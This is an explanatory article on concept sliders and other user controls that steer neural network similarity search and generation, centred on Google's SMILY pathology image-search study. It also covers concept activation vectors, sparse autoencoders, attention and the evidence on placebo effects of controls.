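# User-adjustable concept controls for neural network attention and similarity

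## What a concept control is

A concept control is a setting, often a slider, that lets a person change how much weight a neural network gives to something they can name. For example, a pathologist grading a prostate biopsy gives a search system an image of the tissue, and the system returns similar-looking images from past patients, together with their diagnoses. The grade depends partly on how far the glands have fused together, so she moves a slider labelled "Fused Glands" to the right, and the system returns a new set of images with more fusion, without anyone retraining the network. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built this system, named SMILY, at Google and described it in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*.

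The slider exists because similarity has no single meaning. Two tissue images can resemble each other in their glands, cells, staining or inflammation, and which resemblance matters depends on the diagnosis. Other concept controls act on image classifiers, or on language models, where they change the text the model generates. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) use "concept control" a little more narrowly in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, to mean a targeted change to a network's intermediate representation of an input.

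### Activations, embeddings and similarity

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, an activation of 128 numbers fixes a point in a 128-dimensional space, where distance and angle obey the same formulas. People call an activation an embedding when they use it to represent a whole input and compare that input with others.

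Embeddings are useful because training arranges them by similarity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs producing similar patterns of features end up near one another. This arrangement often carries over to material the network wasn't designed for. SMILY uses a general image network rather than one designed for pathology, but its 128-number embeddings place similar tissue close together.

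One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If b is (4, −3) instead, the two embeddings are perpendicular and the dot product is 0. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and opposite ones score −1. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so doubling every number in a leaves the score unchanged.

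Nearest-neighbour search uses such a measure. The system computes an embedding for every item in its database ahead of time. It then embeds each incoming query, measures how close each stored item is to it, and returns the closest ones (SMILY shows about 15 to a page). A designer can therefore alter the results without changing the database by moving the query point or changing the formula for closeness.

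### Directions that stand for concepts

Moving the query point helps only if some direction in the space corresponds to "more fused glands". The best-known reason to expect such directions comes from word embeddings. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the example that the embedding of "King", minus that of "Man", plus that of "Woman", is closest to the embedding of "Queen". Subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" applies the step from "Man" to "Woman". If that step also leads from "King" to "Queen", and works for other pairs, it serves as a direction for gender, even though nobody taught the network that concept.

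Given a direction v for a concept, the dot product v · h measures how much of the concept an activation h contains. Adding αv to h, where α is the strength of the control, increases this amount, by exactly α if v has length 1.

Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "linear": a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, adding a direction to the activation can steer the output, and the whole activation is a sum of such directions. A control depends mostly on steering. Reading is usually easier to demonstrate, but a concept that a classifier can read from an activation may not affect what the network does next.

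Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. Its strong version is that networks represent every feature as a direction, and its weak version is that they represent some features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. Word arithmetic is also unreliable. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The hypothesis has partial theoretical support. A language model scores each possible next word by a dot product with the model's last activation, and there are proofs that concepts should form directions at that point. The proofs do not cover the earlier layers, where many controls act.

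The wording of the concept matters too. Lee, Canby and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear classifiers trained to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the experimenters used "my stone" and "your stone" instead. The network had encoded the information as a direction, but the experimenters had first looked for it under a different description. Failing to find a direction for a concept therefore does not show that the network lacks one, and a direction found in one layer of one network is weak evidence about any other.

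### Concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction learned from examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. To get a CAV for stripes, one runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The CAV is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the striped side, because that is the shortest way across. The method does not change the network, and the concept need not have been part of the network's training. As a check, Kim and colleagues sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.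 They also warned that a random set of pictures yields a CAV too, so the existence of a vector proves nothing about the concept.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the network's activations, with no concept in hand. The usual motivation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, is that a layer seems to encode many more features than it has numbers. The features then have to share, and any single number responds to several unrelated things. (This is still a hypothesis for large language models.) An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

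h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions. There are usually several times as many of them as there are numbers in h, and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one input. Each direction, with its level of activity z, is an SAE feature. People or automated tools work out afterwards what a feature seems to represent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model wrote more about the bridge. Barez and colleagues note that many features may be illusory or may have no causal role in the network.

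### Two senses of attention

Users of these tools often say that they want the network to pay attention to something. One of the pathologists whom Cai and colleagues consulted imagined telling the system, "I don't want you to look at the inflammation". Attention in this everyday sense means which features count, and it closely resembles what psychologists call feature-based attention. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes experiments in which people receive a cue to attend to a particular orientation and then detect faint patterns better when they have that orientation. The effect in the brain spreads over the whole visual field.

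In machine learning the word also has a technical sense, which comes from the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed it for machine translation. A transformer divides its input into positions, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and holds an activation for each. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. For every position, the network multiplies the activation by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position. These scores decide how much of each position's value goes into the update. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

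Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The term dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Dot products of long lists tend to be large, and dividing by √dₖ keeps them in a range where training works well. Softmax turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose keys have 64 entries, as in the original model, and one query gives dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights, and the update is 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. The original model ran eight such calculations in parallel in each attention layer. Each is called an attention head and has its own matrices and weights.

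An attention weight measures how much one position draws on another. It doesn't show which property of that position matters, since the value may carry a word's meaning, its grammar or something with no name. It is also not a dependable measure of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often failed to correlate with other measures of how much each input mattered, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as if they could vary independently of the parameters that compute them. The objection has some merit, but other evidence also suggests that attention weights are an unreliable measure of importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which removing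 words with high attention weights often had little effect, while removing words with low ones sometimes ruined the prediction.

SMILY's slider changes attention only in the everyday sense. It moves the query image's embedding after the network has processed the image, so the attention weights don't change. (A query image is unrelated to an attention query.) A tool that raises the attention weight on a word changes attention in the technical sense, but whether it also makes some concept count for more needs to be tested.

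### Where the idea came from

People wanted to steer searches before these networks existed. Early systems for searching images by content compared colours, textures and shapes, which often had little to do with what the user saw in the picture. *Relevance feedback* (Rui, Huang and colleagues, 1998) took up a remedy in which the user marks the relevant results and the system searches again. This method lets people show what they want without naming it, but it works poorly when every good example shares an unwanted feature. In 2013, word-vector arithmetic suggested that a named concept could have its own direction. CAVs, formally published in 2018, let people find such a direction in an existing network for a concept they chose. A year later, SMILY combined the two approaches, with sliders for concepts and a separate tool for marking good results. Four of its authors had also worked on the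 CAV paper.

### From a concept to a working control

The builder of a control first chooses a concept, and some concepts are better candidates than others. Li warns in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on CAVs, that an abstract concept such as happiness needs many more examples than a concrete one. The builder then finds a representation of the concept in the network, which can be a CAV, an SAE feature or, in models that handle both images and text, the embedding of a written description, and connects it to a setting. In SMILY, moving the slider to +0.5 replaces the query embedding q with q + 0.5v, where v is the CAV. Other designs change the attention weights or an activation halfway through the network.

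The next step is to choose a strength, α, that is large enough for users to notice a difference but not so large that the results fill up with things nobody requested. Moderate strengths also need to be checked for side effects, because concept directions are seldom perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a full step along one is also 0.6 of a step along the other. This overlap is called entanglement, and it sometimes reflects the world rather than a fault in the method. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues point out that wheels are round and cars have wheels, so changing "round" can also alter "wheel" and "car". The last step is to test faithfulness, which is how closely the control matches what the network computes and uses.

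We can ask of any concept control whether it does what its label says, whether it leaves everything else unchanged, and whether it reflects what the network computes. Users can often judge the first by looking at the results. The second, preservation, is harder to establish because someone has to measure properties not named on the slider. The third, faithfulness, is harder still, and good results are not enough to establish it. Language models, for instance, have a direction that makes them more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering with this direction does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

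## How people use concept sliders

Before building any sliders, Cai and colleagues spent several months learning what pathologists wanted from a search for similar images. They met three pathologists for an hour roughly every other week, first with paper mock-ups and later with working software. The pathologists described how they make a differential diagnosis, which means telling a disease apart from others that look like it. They form a hypothesis, list the alternatives and compare the evidence until one seems most likely. In prostate cancer, the hypotheses are often neighbouring Gleason grades, which indicate how severe the cancer probably is. Two grades can look much alike under the microscope, but the choice between them can decide whether a patient has chemotherapy, surgery or no immediate treatment.

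A pathologist who suspects grade 3 wants to see more than the closest matches. One of the three pathologists wanted a "safety net" of similar-looking images with other diagnoses, in case one of those fitted better. The pathologists also wanted to choose which feature the search should use, since the right one could change even within a single case. Some features were in a specific part of the image, such as one odd gland, while others ran through the whole tissue. The pathologists had their own words for the tissue-wide features, including "sheets", "rosette" and "silky".

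### Three ways to refine a search

SMILY offers three tools for steering the search. With refine-by-region, the pathologist draws a box around part of the image and SMILY searches again using only that part. This helps when the feature of interest is small and next to a large, irrelevant one. The network accepts only images of certain shapes, so if someone draws a long thin box, SMILY outlines in red the area it will use.

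Refine-by-example is for patterns that a pathologist can't isolate with a box. The pathologist marks a few good search results, and SMILY averages their embeddings and searches with that average. The search no longer uses the original image, because people in early trials found the results easier to interpret that way.

The refine-by-concept sliders help when neither the query nor the results clearly show the feature a pathologist wants, or when that feature keeps appearing with something unwanted. A pathologist can also use them to ask a hypothetical question, such as what the diagnosis would be if the glands were more fused. Pathologists chose the concepts, which cover tissue structures, visual patterns and artefacts of slide preparation. Separate filters limit the results to particular diagnoses, so a user can compare only grades 3 and 4.

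### A blind test of the tools

Cai and colleagues first tested whether each tool had its intended effect. They tested the sliders on four concepts: the amount of stroma (the supporting tissue around the glands), overstaining with the pink dye eosin, fused glands and tubular glands. A pathologist picked ten query images for each concept, and SMILY ran every search with and without the slider shift. Pathologists then rated how much of the concept each set of results contained on a seven-point scale, without knowing which set was which. The tests of the other two tools were similar, but the refine-by-region test used only ten images and one kind of feature.

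| Tool | Query images | Mean rating with the tool | Mean rating without it | Cases with more of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine-by-region | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Refine-by-example | 40 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Refine-by-concept | 40 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 99% |

Refine-by-example and the sliders used the same 40 images, so their results are directly comparable. In 7% of cases, refine-by-example reduced the presence of the concept, either because the first results contained no good examples or because the examples mixed several features.

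The ratings are good evidence that the sliders change the concepts they are labeled with. They are less informative about preservation, because the raters scored only the labeled concept. Cai and colleagues made one relevant check, in which they showed another pathologist the sets of images without the concept names and asked which concepts each slider seemed to capture. The pathologist identified most of them and added nothing extraneous. For Fused Glands, however, the pathologist also named three other concepts, and said that two of them tend to accompany fused glands in real tissue. The check involved only one person and a handful of sliders, but it takes little effort, and few later studies have tried anything like it.

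### The study of 12 pathologists

Cai and colleagues then watched 12 pathologists use the system. The participants had 1 to 20 years of experience after residency, about 10 on average. Each diagnosed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a conventional interface that showed the most similar images in a ranked grid. To avoid a trivial task, the researchers chose images on which pathologists had disagreed. Two lay on the border between grades, two had an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained a mixture of patterns. The order varied at random, and participants knew the interfaces only as "Version A" and "Version B".

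On seven-point scales, the pathologists rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis than those they found with the conventional interface (4.7 against 3.7), and said the work took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). Their frustration didn't differ. They also considered SMILY more capable (6.0 against 4.7) and were much more willing to keep using it in their practice (5.6 against 2.7). The largest gap was in benevolence (5.8 against 2.6), a standard component of trust that concerns whether a system seems to serve the user's interests. All 12 preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally".

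Diagnostic accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Twelve people each made three diagnoses with each interface, so the study compared 36 diagnoses with 36. If pathologists get about 70% of such cases right, chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 percentage points. SMILY could therefore have made the diagnoses noticeably better or worse without the study detecting it. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would need a full clinical trial.

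The study's design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the sliders from that of the other two tools, since the conventional interface lacked all three. People may have preferred SMILY partly because they could do something when the first results were poor. With the conventional interface, they went through 2.6 pages of results on average, and one compared it to flipping through a book. With SMILY they averaged 0.4 pages, because they usually stayed on the first page and refined the search.

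### What the pathologists did with the sliders

The pathologists moved back and forth between the tools within a single case. Many began by cropping the image and then made finer adjustments with examples and sliders. Marking examples came naturally to them, but a round of refine-by-example took a median of 86 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for a slider adjustment. They usually marked only about two examples at a time, and when the results changed slightly, they couldn't always tell whether the search was improving.

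Sliders required a different kind of thinking, because users had to decide which feature made the image look the way it did. They were most useful in borderline cases. The extent of gland fusion helps distinguish grade 3 from grade 4, so some pathologists moved the Fused Glands slider back and forth to see earlier patients' tissue, ranging from unfused to fused, along with their diagnoses. They then judged where the new case lay on that range. This is probably the best use of a concept slider in the study. The slider supplies images for comparison, and the pathologist still judges the case by looking at the patient's own tissue.

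Sliders also got people out of dead ends. One pathologist kept marking examples that shared the query image's unwanted stroma, so each round brought back more stroma, until he switched to a concept slider. Another user noticed that the list of sliders was itself a reminder. Seeing one for luminal flattening, a change in the shape of the glands' inner spaces, suggested a line of thought that "would not have come to mind on its own". (One participant said that the tools had prompted a lot of thinking, "maybe too much".)

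Pathologists' most surprising use of SMILY's tools was to test their theories about why a search had returned something odd. One suspected that a second gland in the picture was misleading the search, and wanted to crop it out and search again. Another kept getting images of a precancerous condition and began to doubt their own reading of the tissue. Removing the suspect feature was a way to find out whether the system had picked up something the doctor had missed or was simply wrong. *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (Hegde and Cai, 2019), a post on Google's research blog, adds that some users found concepts they suspected the search was ignoring.

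Cropping the image is a better test than moving a slider. Cropping changes the network's input, so if the odd results disappear, the removed region probably contributed to them. A slider only shifts the finished embedding, by the same amount for every image. A user who turns up a concept will see more of it whether or not the network had neglected it. The new results may be more useful, but they are weak evidence that the network had neglected the concept.

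### Overshoot and look-alikes

At its maximum setting, the Fused Glands slider sometimes returned tissue that went beyond fused glands. Some results instead showed benign stroma, whose small dots look rather like extremely fused glands. The pathologists found this jarring because the two conflict biologically, but they accepted extra concepts that normally occur with the one they had asked for. Cai and colleagues describe such cases as rare and suggest including look-alikes among the negative examples when training the concept's direction.

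People noticed when they had moved the slider too far and moved it back, which is easy enough when the results are pictures and the user is an expert. Later work on language models found a similar limit. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Diallo and colleagues in which 190 people rated text from a model steered towards one of six emotions, at eight strengths. Stronger steering made the emotion more intense, but past a certain point the text became less and less coherent. A slider's useful range therefore ends some way before the largest setting that still has an effect.

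### Searching for the answer one wants

One pathologist worried that influencing the search too much would make the results reflect their own interpretation. SMILY had been returning grade 4 images, and this user wanted to keep them while adjusting the slider. Cai and colleagues concluded that users wanted to control the visual features without changing the diagnostic categories. That isn't always possible, because gland fusion helps define the grade, so a slider that changes fusion ought to change the mix of diagnoses too.

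Several pathologists used their searches to gauge how likely a diagnosis was as they went along, and felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images from the category they had in mind. This reassurance can be misleading. If a pathologist suspects grade 4 and raises the Fused Glands slider, more grade 4 cases will appear because fused glands are typical of grade 4. Much the same would happen if the patient had grade 3, so the new images are weak evidence about the patient's grade.

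Cai and colleagues warn that refinement tools risk encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it too much weight. They add that users may believe their results are improving when they are not. They found no sign of worse decisions, but with only 36 diagnoses per interface, they could have missed a substantial effect.

### Trust, satisfaction and controls that do nothing

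In this study, pathologists' trust in SMILY rose a great deal without a detectable change in diagnostic accuracy. The added trust may be justified, since a tool that lets a doctor correct a bad search is more useful than one that doesn't. But people can also like a control for reasons unrelated to what it does.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied how people respond to settings for a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control behaved randomly. Users of a faulty concept slider might do the same.

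The size of this placebo effect is in doubt. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro and her co-author Karahalios, later tried to explain it in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). In their main experiment, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that showed a random portion of the feed, and others had no slider. In the original study, satisfaction rose by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. A smaller follow-up with regular Twitter users also found little effect.

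Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the discrepancy. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider had the real benefit of letting people see more posts. In the new experiment, people could keep scrolling instead. Fewer than a third of those who had a slider touched it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether or not the slider worked. The best explanation for this pattern is that people expected the slider to help and judged the feed accordingly. Having a control on the screen, or clicking a button that swapped two posts, made no practical difference to satisfaction.

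Other research also suggests that the effect depends on the circumstances. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it did improve their chances. On the other hand, *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)* describes two experiments in which people solved word puzzles, some of them believing that an adaptive AI system was helping. There was no such system, but the belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and those expectations stayed higher after they had done the puzzles.

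A placebo effect could explain part of SMILY's trust and usefulness ratings, but not the outcome of its blind test, in which the raters didn't know which results came from a slider. The study had no sham slider, so we can't tell how large that part is. The small effect in the 2025 experiment suggests that it may be modest, although using a Twitter feed for a minute is very different from diagnosing cancer.

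### Like and dislike buttons

Some systems use buttons where SMILY uses sliders. *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) lets people correct an image classifier without writing code. For each class, such as "TV monitor", the system trains a small model to imitate a large network. The small model adds up weighted scores for 584 named concepts, so users can see how much each concept counts. They click a like button if they think a concept such as "crt screen" should count for more, and a dislike button if they see no reason for one such as "bookcase" to matter. The system then briefly retrains the small model, requiring a liked concept to have at least 1.1 times its old weight and a disliked one at most 0.9 times.

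A click sets only the direction of a change, and retraining determines the amount, so the user doesn't have to choose a number. But the change applies to every image the small model processes from then on, while a SMILY slider affects one search. Neither method changes the large network.

*InFiConD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, reuses the idea in a system for training small models to replace large ones. Ten computer science students were asked to adjust small models for bicycles and TV monitors until they were more accurate than the large network. All ten succeeded, after an average of 4.5 rounds of adjustment for bicycles and 2.5 for monitors. Eight gave the top mark of 7 for how easy the concepts were to understand, and the other two gave 6. The InterVLS paper describes a study with the same number of students, the same two tasks and the same average time for the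 first task, so the two studies are best counted as one piece of evidence.

This study measured whether the model itself improved, which the SMILY study could not do. But it tested only one interface, so it can't show that buttons are better than sliders or ordinary programming. A chart beside each concept also showed the students how accuracy would probably change if they raised or lowered its weight, so they could have done well by following the charts without thinking much about bicycles. In a worked example from the InFiConD paper, turning up the concepts related to TV monitors cut the rate of missed monitors by about 4 percentage points but raised the rate of false alarms by 1.4 points. Adjusting irrelevant concepts such as "bookcase" then improved overall performance.

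Huang and colleagues describe Drava (Wang, L'Yi and Gehlenborg, 2023) as a system in which the network learns its own dimensions of variation and users explore a collection through them by looking at many small images side by side. Users must then match these dimensions to human concepts. SMILY's users don't have to do this, because their sliders begin with concepts that pathologists named.

### Sliders for network features and for writing

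Two studies from 2026 gave users newer kinds of control. In one, Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they corrected mistakes by CLIP, a network that matches images with text. In one task, words written across a picture had misled the network. In the other, swapping a man for a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. Participants first saw a ranked list of the SAE features behind each prediction, then got sliders to turn individual features down or up.

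All eight participants corrected both mistakes. In the first task, one participant turned down the features that responded to text and turned up those for bananas, which raised "banana" to 80% and lowered "zebra" from 72% to 11%. Before they had sliders, two participants strongly trusted the explanations because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on having seen the prediction change. This is a better reason because they had at least tested the feature, though only on the image in front of them. Three participants pointed out that fixing one prediction doesn't show that the fix works elsewhere, though they had not seen a fix fail. The tasks were also easy. One participant fixed the first mistake by trial and error in four attempts, without identifying the problem.

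Seven of the eight participants worked mainly by turning features down. Labarta and colleagues suspect that their interface encouraged this by listing first the features that contributed most to the wrong answer. Each slider multiplied a feature's activity by a number between 0 and 2, so the lowest setting removed the feature and the highest doubled it. Only one participant understood this. Others thought they were changing the network's weights or retraining it. The misunderstanding matters in practice because doubling zero still gives zero, so these sliders cannot introduce a concept that is absent from the image. SMILY's sliders can, because they add a fixed direction.

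*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) starts from the observation that people often know a draft is wrong without being able to say how. Its system has a language model write several answers to the same request, finds the main ways they differ, and offers one to three of these as sliders with labels such as "Warmth". Sixteen people revised texts with this system and with an ordinary prompt box connected to the same model. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the sliders, and felt about equally successful with both. They also found the suggested dimensions useful, and 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

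This fits the pathologist's remark about luminal flattening. A visible slider makes people consider a feature they would not have brought up themselves. This is almost always helpful in creative writing, but in diagnosis an irrelevant feature is a distraction, and the choice of sliders will influence which possibilities a doctor examines. As in the SMILY study, the main benefits were to users' experience of the work.

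### When users are unsure about a concept

Designers of concept controls mostly assume that users know which concepts are present. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied networks that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and let a person correct those predictions. Corrections normally make the final answer more accurate, but they helped much less when the researchers simulated people who were unsure. Training the networks on uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit, provided the labels weren't too uncertain.

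The researchers then asked 89 people recruited online to describe 28 properties of two birds each. Participants selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how probable each was. Most were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were far off. On average, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and many answers were exactly 0 or 100. When the researchers fed these judgements to the networks as corrections, some made a wrong classification right, and others made a right one wrong.

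The participants were not bird experts, and the networks had got about half the pictures wrong, so the figures don't carry over to pathologists. But experts can also be uncertain when they can't see the feature they need. A bird's tail may be hidden in the picture, and a tissue sample may not include what a pathologist needs to see.

Coarser answers also cause problems, because someone has to convert them into numbers. An older set of bird labels recorded confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that the network's accuracy could change dramatically depending on which number they substituted for "probably". Like and dislike buttons pose a similar problem, since the designer has to decide how much weight to give a click.

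A slider setting is precise, but its meaning can be ambiguous. Someone who sets Fused Glands to half may want moderately more fusion, or may be unsure whether fusion matters. SMILY would move the query by the same amount in both cases. A control designed for uncertain users would need a separate way to record how sure they are.

### Design advice

Overshoot is the easiest problem to prevent. Designers can test a slider along its whole length, then end it or mark a warning where the results stop making sense. They could use the format of the listening study in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), in which listeners sweep through seven strengths of a musical concept, such as piano or tempo, and rate how natural and gradual the change sounds. A reset button and a clear neutral position also help, since the pathologists often backtracked.

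Both ends of a slider need an explanation. SMILY's early users expected the opposite end of the Fused Glands slider to show separate glands, but it sometimes showed no glands, so the designers trained some sliders on opposing concepts. DimSteer shows a sample of text from each end. Examples generally seem to work better than descriptions. Seven of the eight participants in Labarta and colleagues' study valued the sample images for each feature, and four found the written descriptions confusing. A short note on what the slider does to the network would also have helped most participants.

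Users also need to see what else has changed. Mallavarapu and Gu highlight every word that differs from the original draft, so a writer who asked for more warmth can check that the facts haven't changed. A search tool could similarly keep the original results beside the new ones. An engineer whom Labarta and colleagues interviewed wanted an overall score that showed whether a local fix was worth its effects elsewhere. InFiConD's history comes fairly close because it lists the change in performance after each adjustment, but a single figure can hide a rise in false alarms.

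Confirmation bias is harder to design against, and in medicine guarding against it matters more than making the slider pleasant to use. Cai and colleagues propose pointing out refinements the user hasn't tried, and alerting the user when a refinement brings up more evidence for a diagnosis outside their current focus. None of these studies tested either idea. A tool could also label its results, for example "with more fused glands", to remind users that they asked for that feature.

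An evaluation of a slider should include a sham one that looks the same but moves the search in a random direction. If users rate both equally highly, their ratings are not evidence that the real slider works. Hsu and colleagues argue that fake controls are rarely ethical in a real product, so sham sliders should be used in studies whose participants have agreed to take part and are told the truth afterwards. For a diagnostic tool, the study should also be large enough to detect a change in accuracy, and should compare the full set of tools with and without the sliders.

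## Learning a concept direction from examples

Building any slider from a concept activation vector starts with sorting examples into two groups. For SMILY, two pathologists marked which of 100 tissue images showed each concept. The builder then picks a layer, fits the linear classifier there and checks it on held-out examples. These later steps are mostly mechanical. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the examples, and many faults in a finished slider come from that choice.

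### How many examples

Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine for some of their concepts. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by comparing CAVs fitted to a few labeled images with the CAV fitted to all 100. With 20 images, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. A step of length 1 along the 20-image CAV therefore moves 0.9 in the direction of the 100-image CAV and 0.44 perpendicular to it. This similarity probably slightly overstates how well small samples work, because the 20 images were presumably among the 100, and vectors fitted to overlapping images tend to agree.

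Results from chest X-rays are much less encouraging. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used a network trained only to compress and reconstruct X-rays. They learned CAVs for several conditions, including atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Each CAV came from 500 images, half of them showing the condition. CAVs for atelectasis from different batches of one dataset had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27, and those from a second dataset only 0.22. When several CAVs were averaged, two such averages from the same dataset had a similarity of about 0.97, but averages from the two different datasets had a similarity of only 0.41.

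Maksudov and colleagues call their vectors stable, which is true of the averaged vectors but hard to accept for the individual ones. Averaging removes sampling noise but not effects specific to one hospital's patients, machines or labels.

The number of labels needed depends on the concept. Atelectasis is small and can appear in different parts of the lung, and its labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so each image probably gave the classifier less information than a SMILY image did. A builder can check a CAV's reliability by fitting it twice, on separate halves of the examples, and computing the cosine similarity of the two results.

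Negative examples are usually easier to get, because random images often work. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that a CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed it on images, text, tables and mixed data. Using four times as many random images thus roughly halves the typical error from sampling them. But the proof treats the concept examples as fixed. A widely used image collection has about 50 examples per concept, and if those are unrepresentative, adding random images will not correct the result.

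### Absence or opposite

The negative examples determine what the lower end of a slider means. In SMILY, turning down the Fused Glands slider sometimes removed the glands altogether. To see why, suppose a simplified activation has two numbers, one for the amount of gland and one for the degree of fusion. Fused glands are then near (1, 1), separate glands near (1, 0), and tissue without glands near (0, 0).

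Suppose the first coordinate represents the presence of glands and the second represents fusion, so fused glands are at (1, 1). If half the negative examples show separate glands and half show no glands, their average is (0.5, 0). The direction from that average to the fused glands is (0.5, 1), so turning the slider down removes glands as well as fusion. If all the negative examples show separate glands, the direction is (0, 1) and the slider changes only fusion.

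Kim and colleagues use the term "relative CAV" for a CAV fitted against an opposing concept, like those used in SMILY. The opposing group can also combine several alternatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for a CAV of stripes. A relative CAV is less reliable on images that belong to neither group. For example, a CAV fitted only to images of fused and separate glands has no training examples of tissue without glands.

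### Whose examples

People may mean different things by the same word. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with film tags such as "violent" and "funny". They worked with embeddings learned from film ratings and used the tags only to find directions in those embeddings. Their negative examples for "violent" were films that a person had given other tags but not that one. They included only people who had used "violent" at least once, because a missing tag tells us little if the person never uses the word.

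Two people may agree on which of two films is more violent but disagree on how violent a film must be to deserve the tag. Göpfert and colleagues call this subjectivity of degree. Their solution is to compare only films tagged by the same person, and to look for a direction v along which the films with the tag score higher than those without it:

v · hᵢ > v · hⱼ

Here hᵢ is the embedding of a film the person gave the tag, and hⱼ is the embedding of a film they didn't. Each person's threshold cancels out in the comparison. In simulated data with varying thresholds, using this comparison raised the rank correlation between the films' order along v and their true order from 0.57 to 0.67.

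Subjectivity of sense is harder to deal with. One person may use "funny" to mean slapstick and another to mean dry political satire, so the two would rank films differently. Göpfert and colleagues divide the users into groups, fit a CAV to each group's tags, move each user to the group whose CAV best fits their tags, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They add groups until the improvement in fit becomes negligible.

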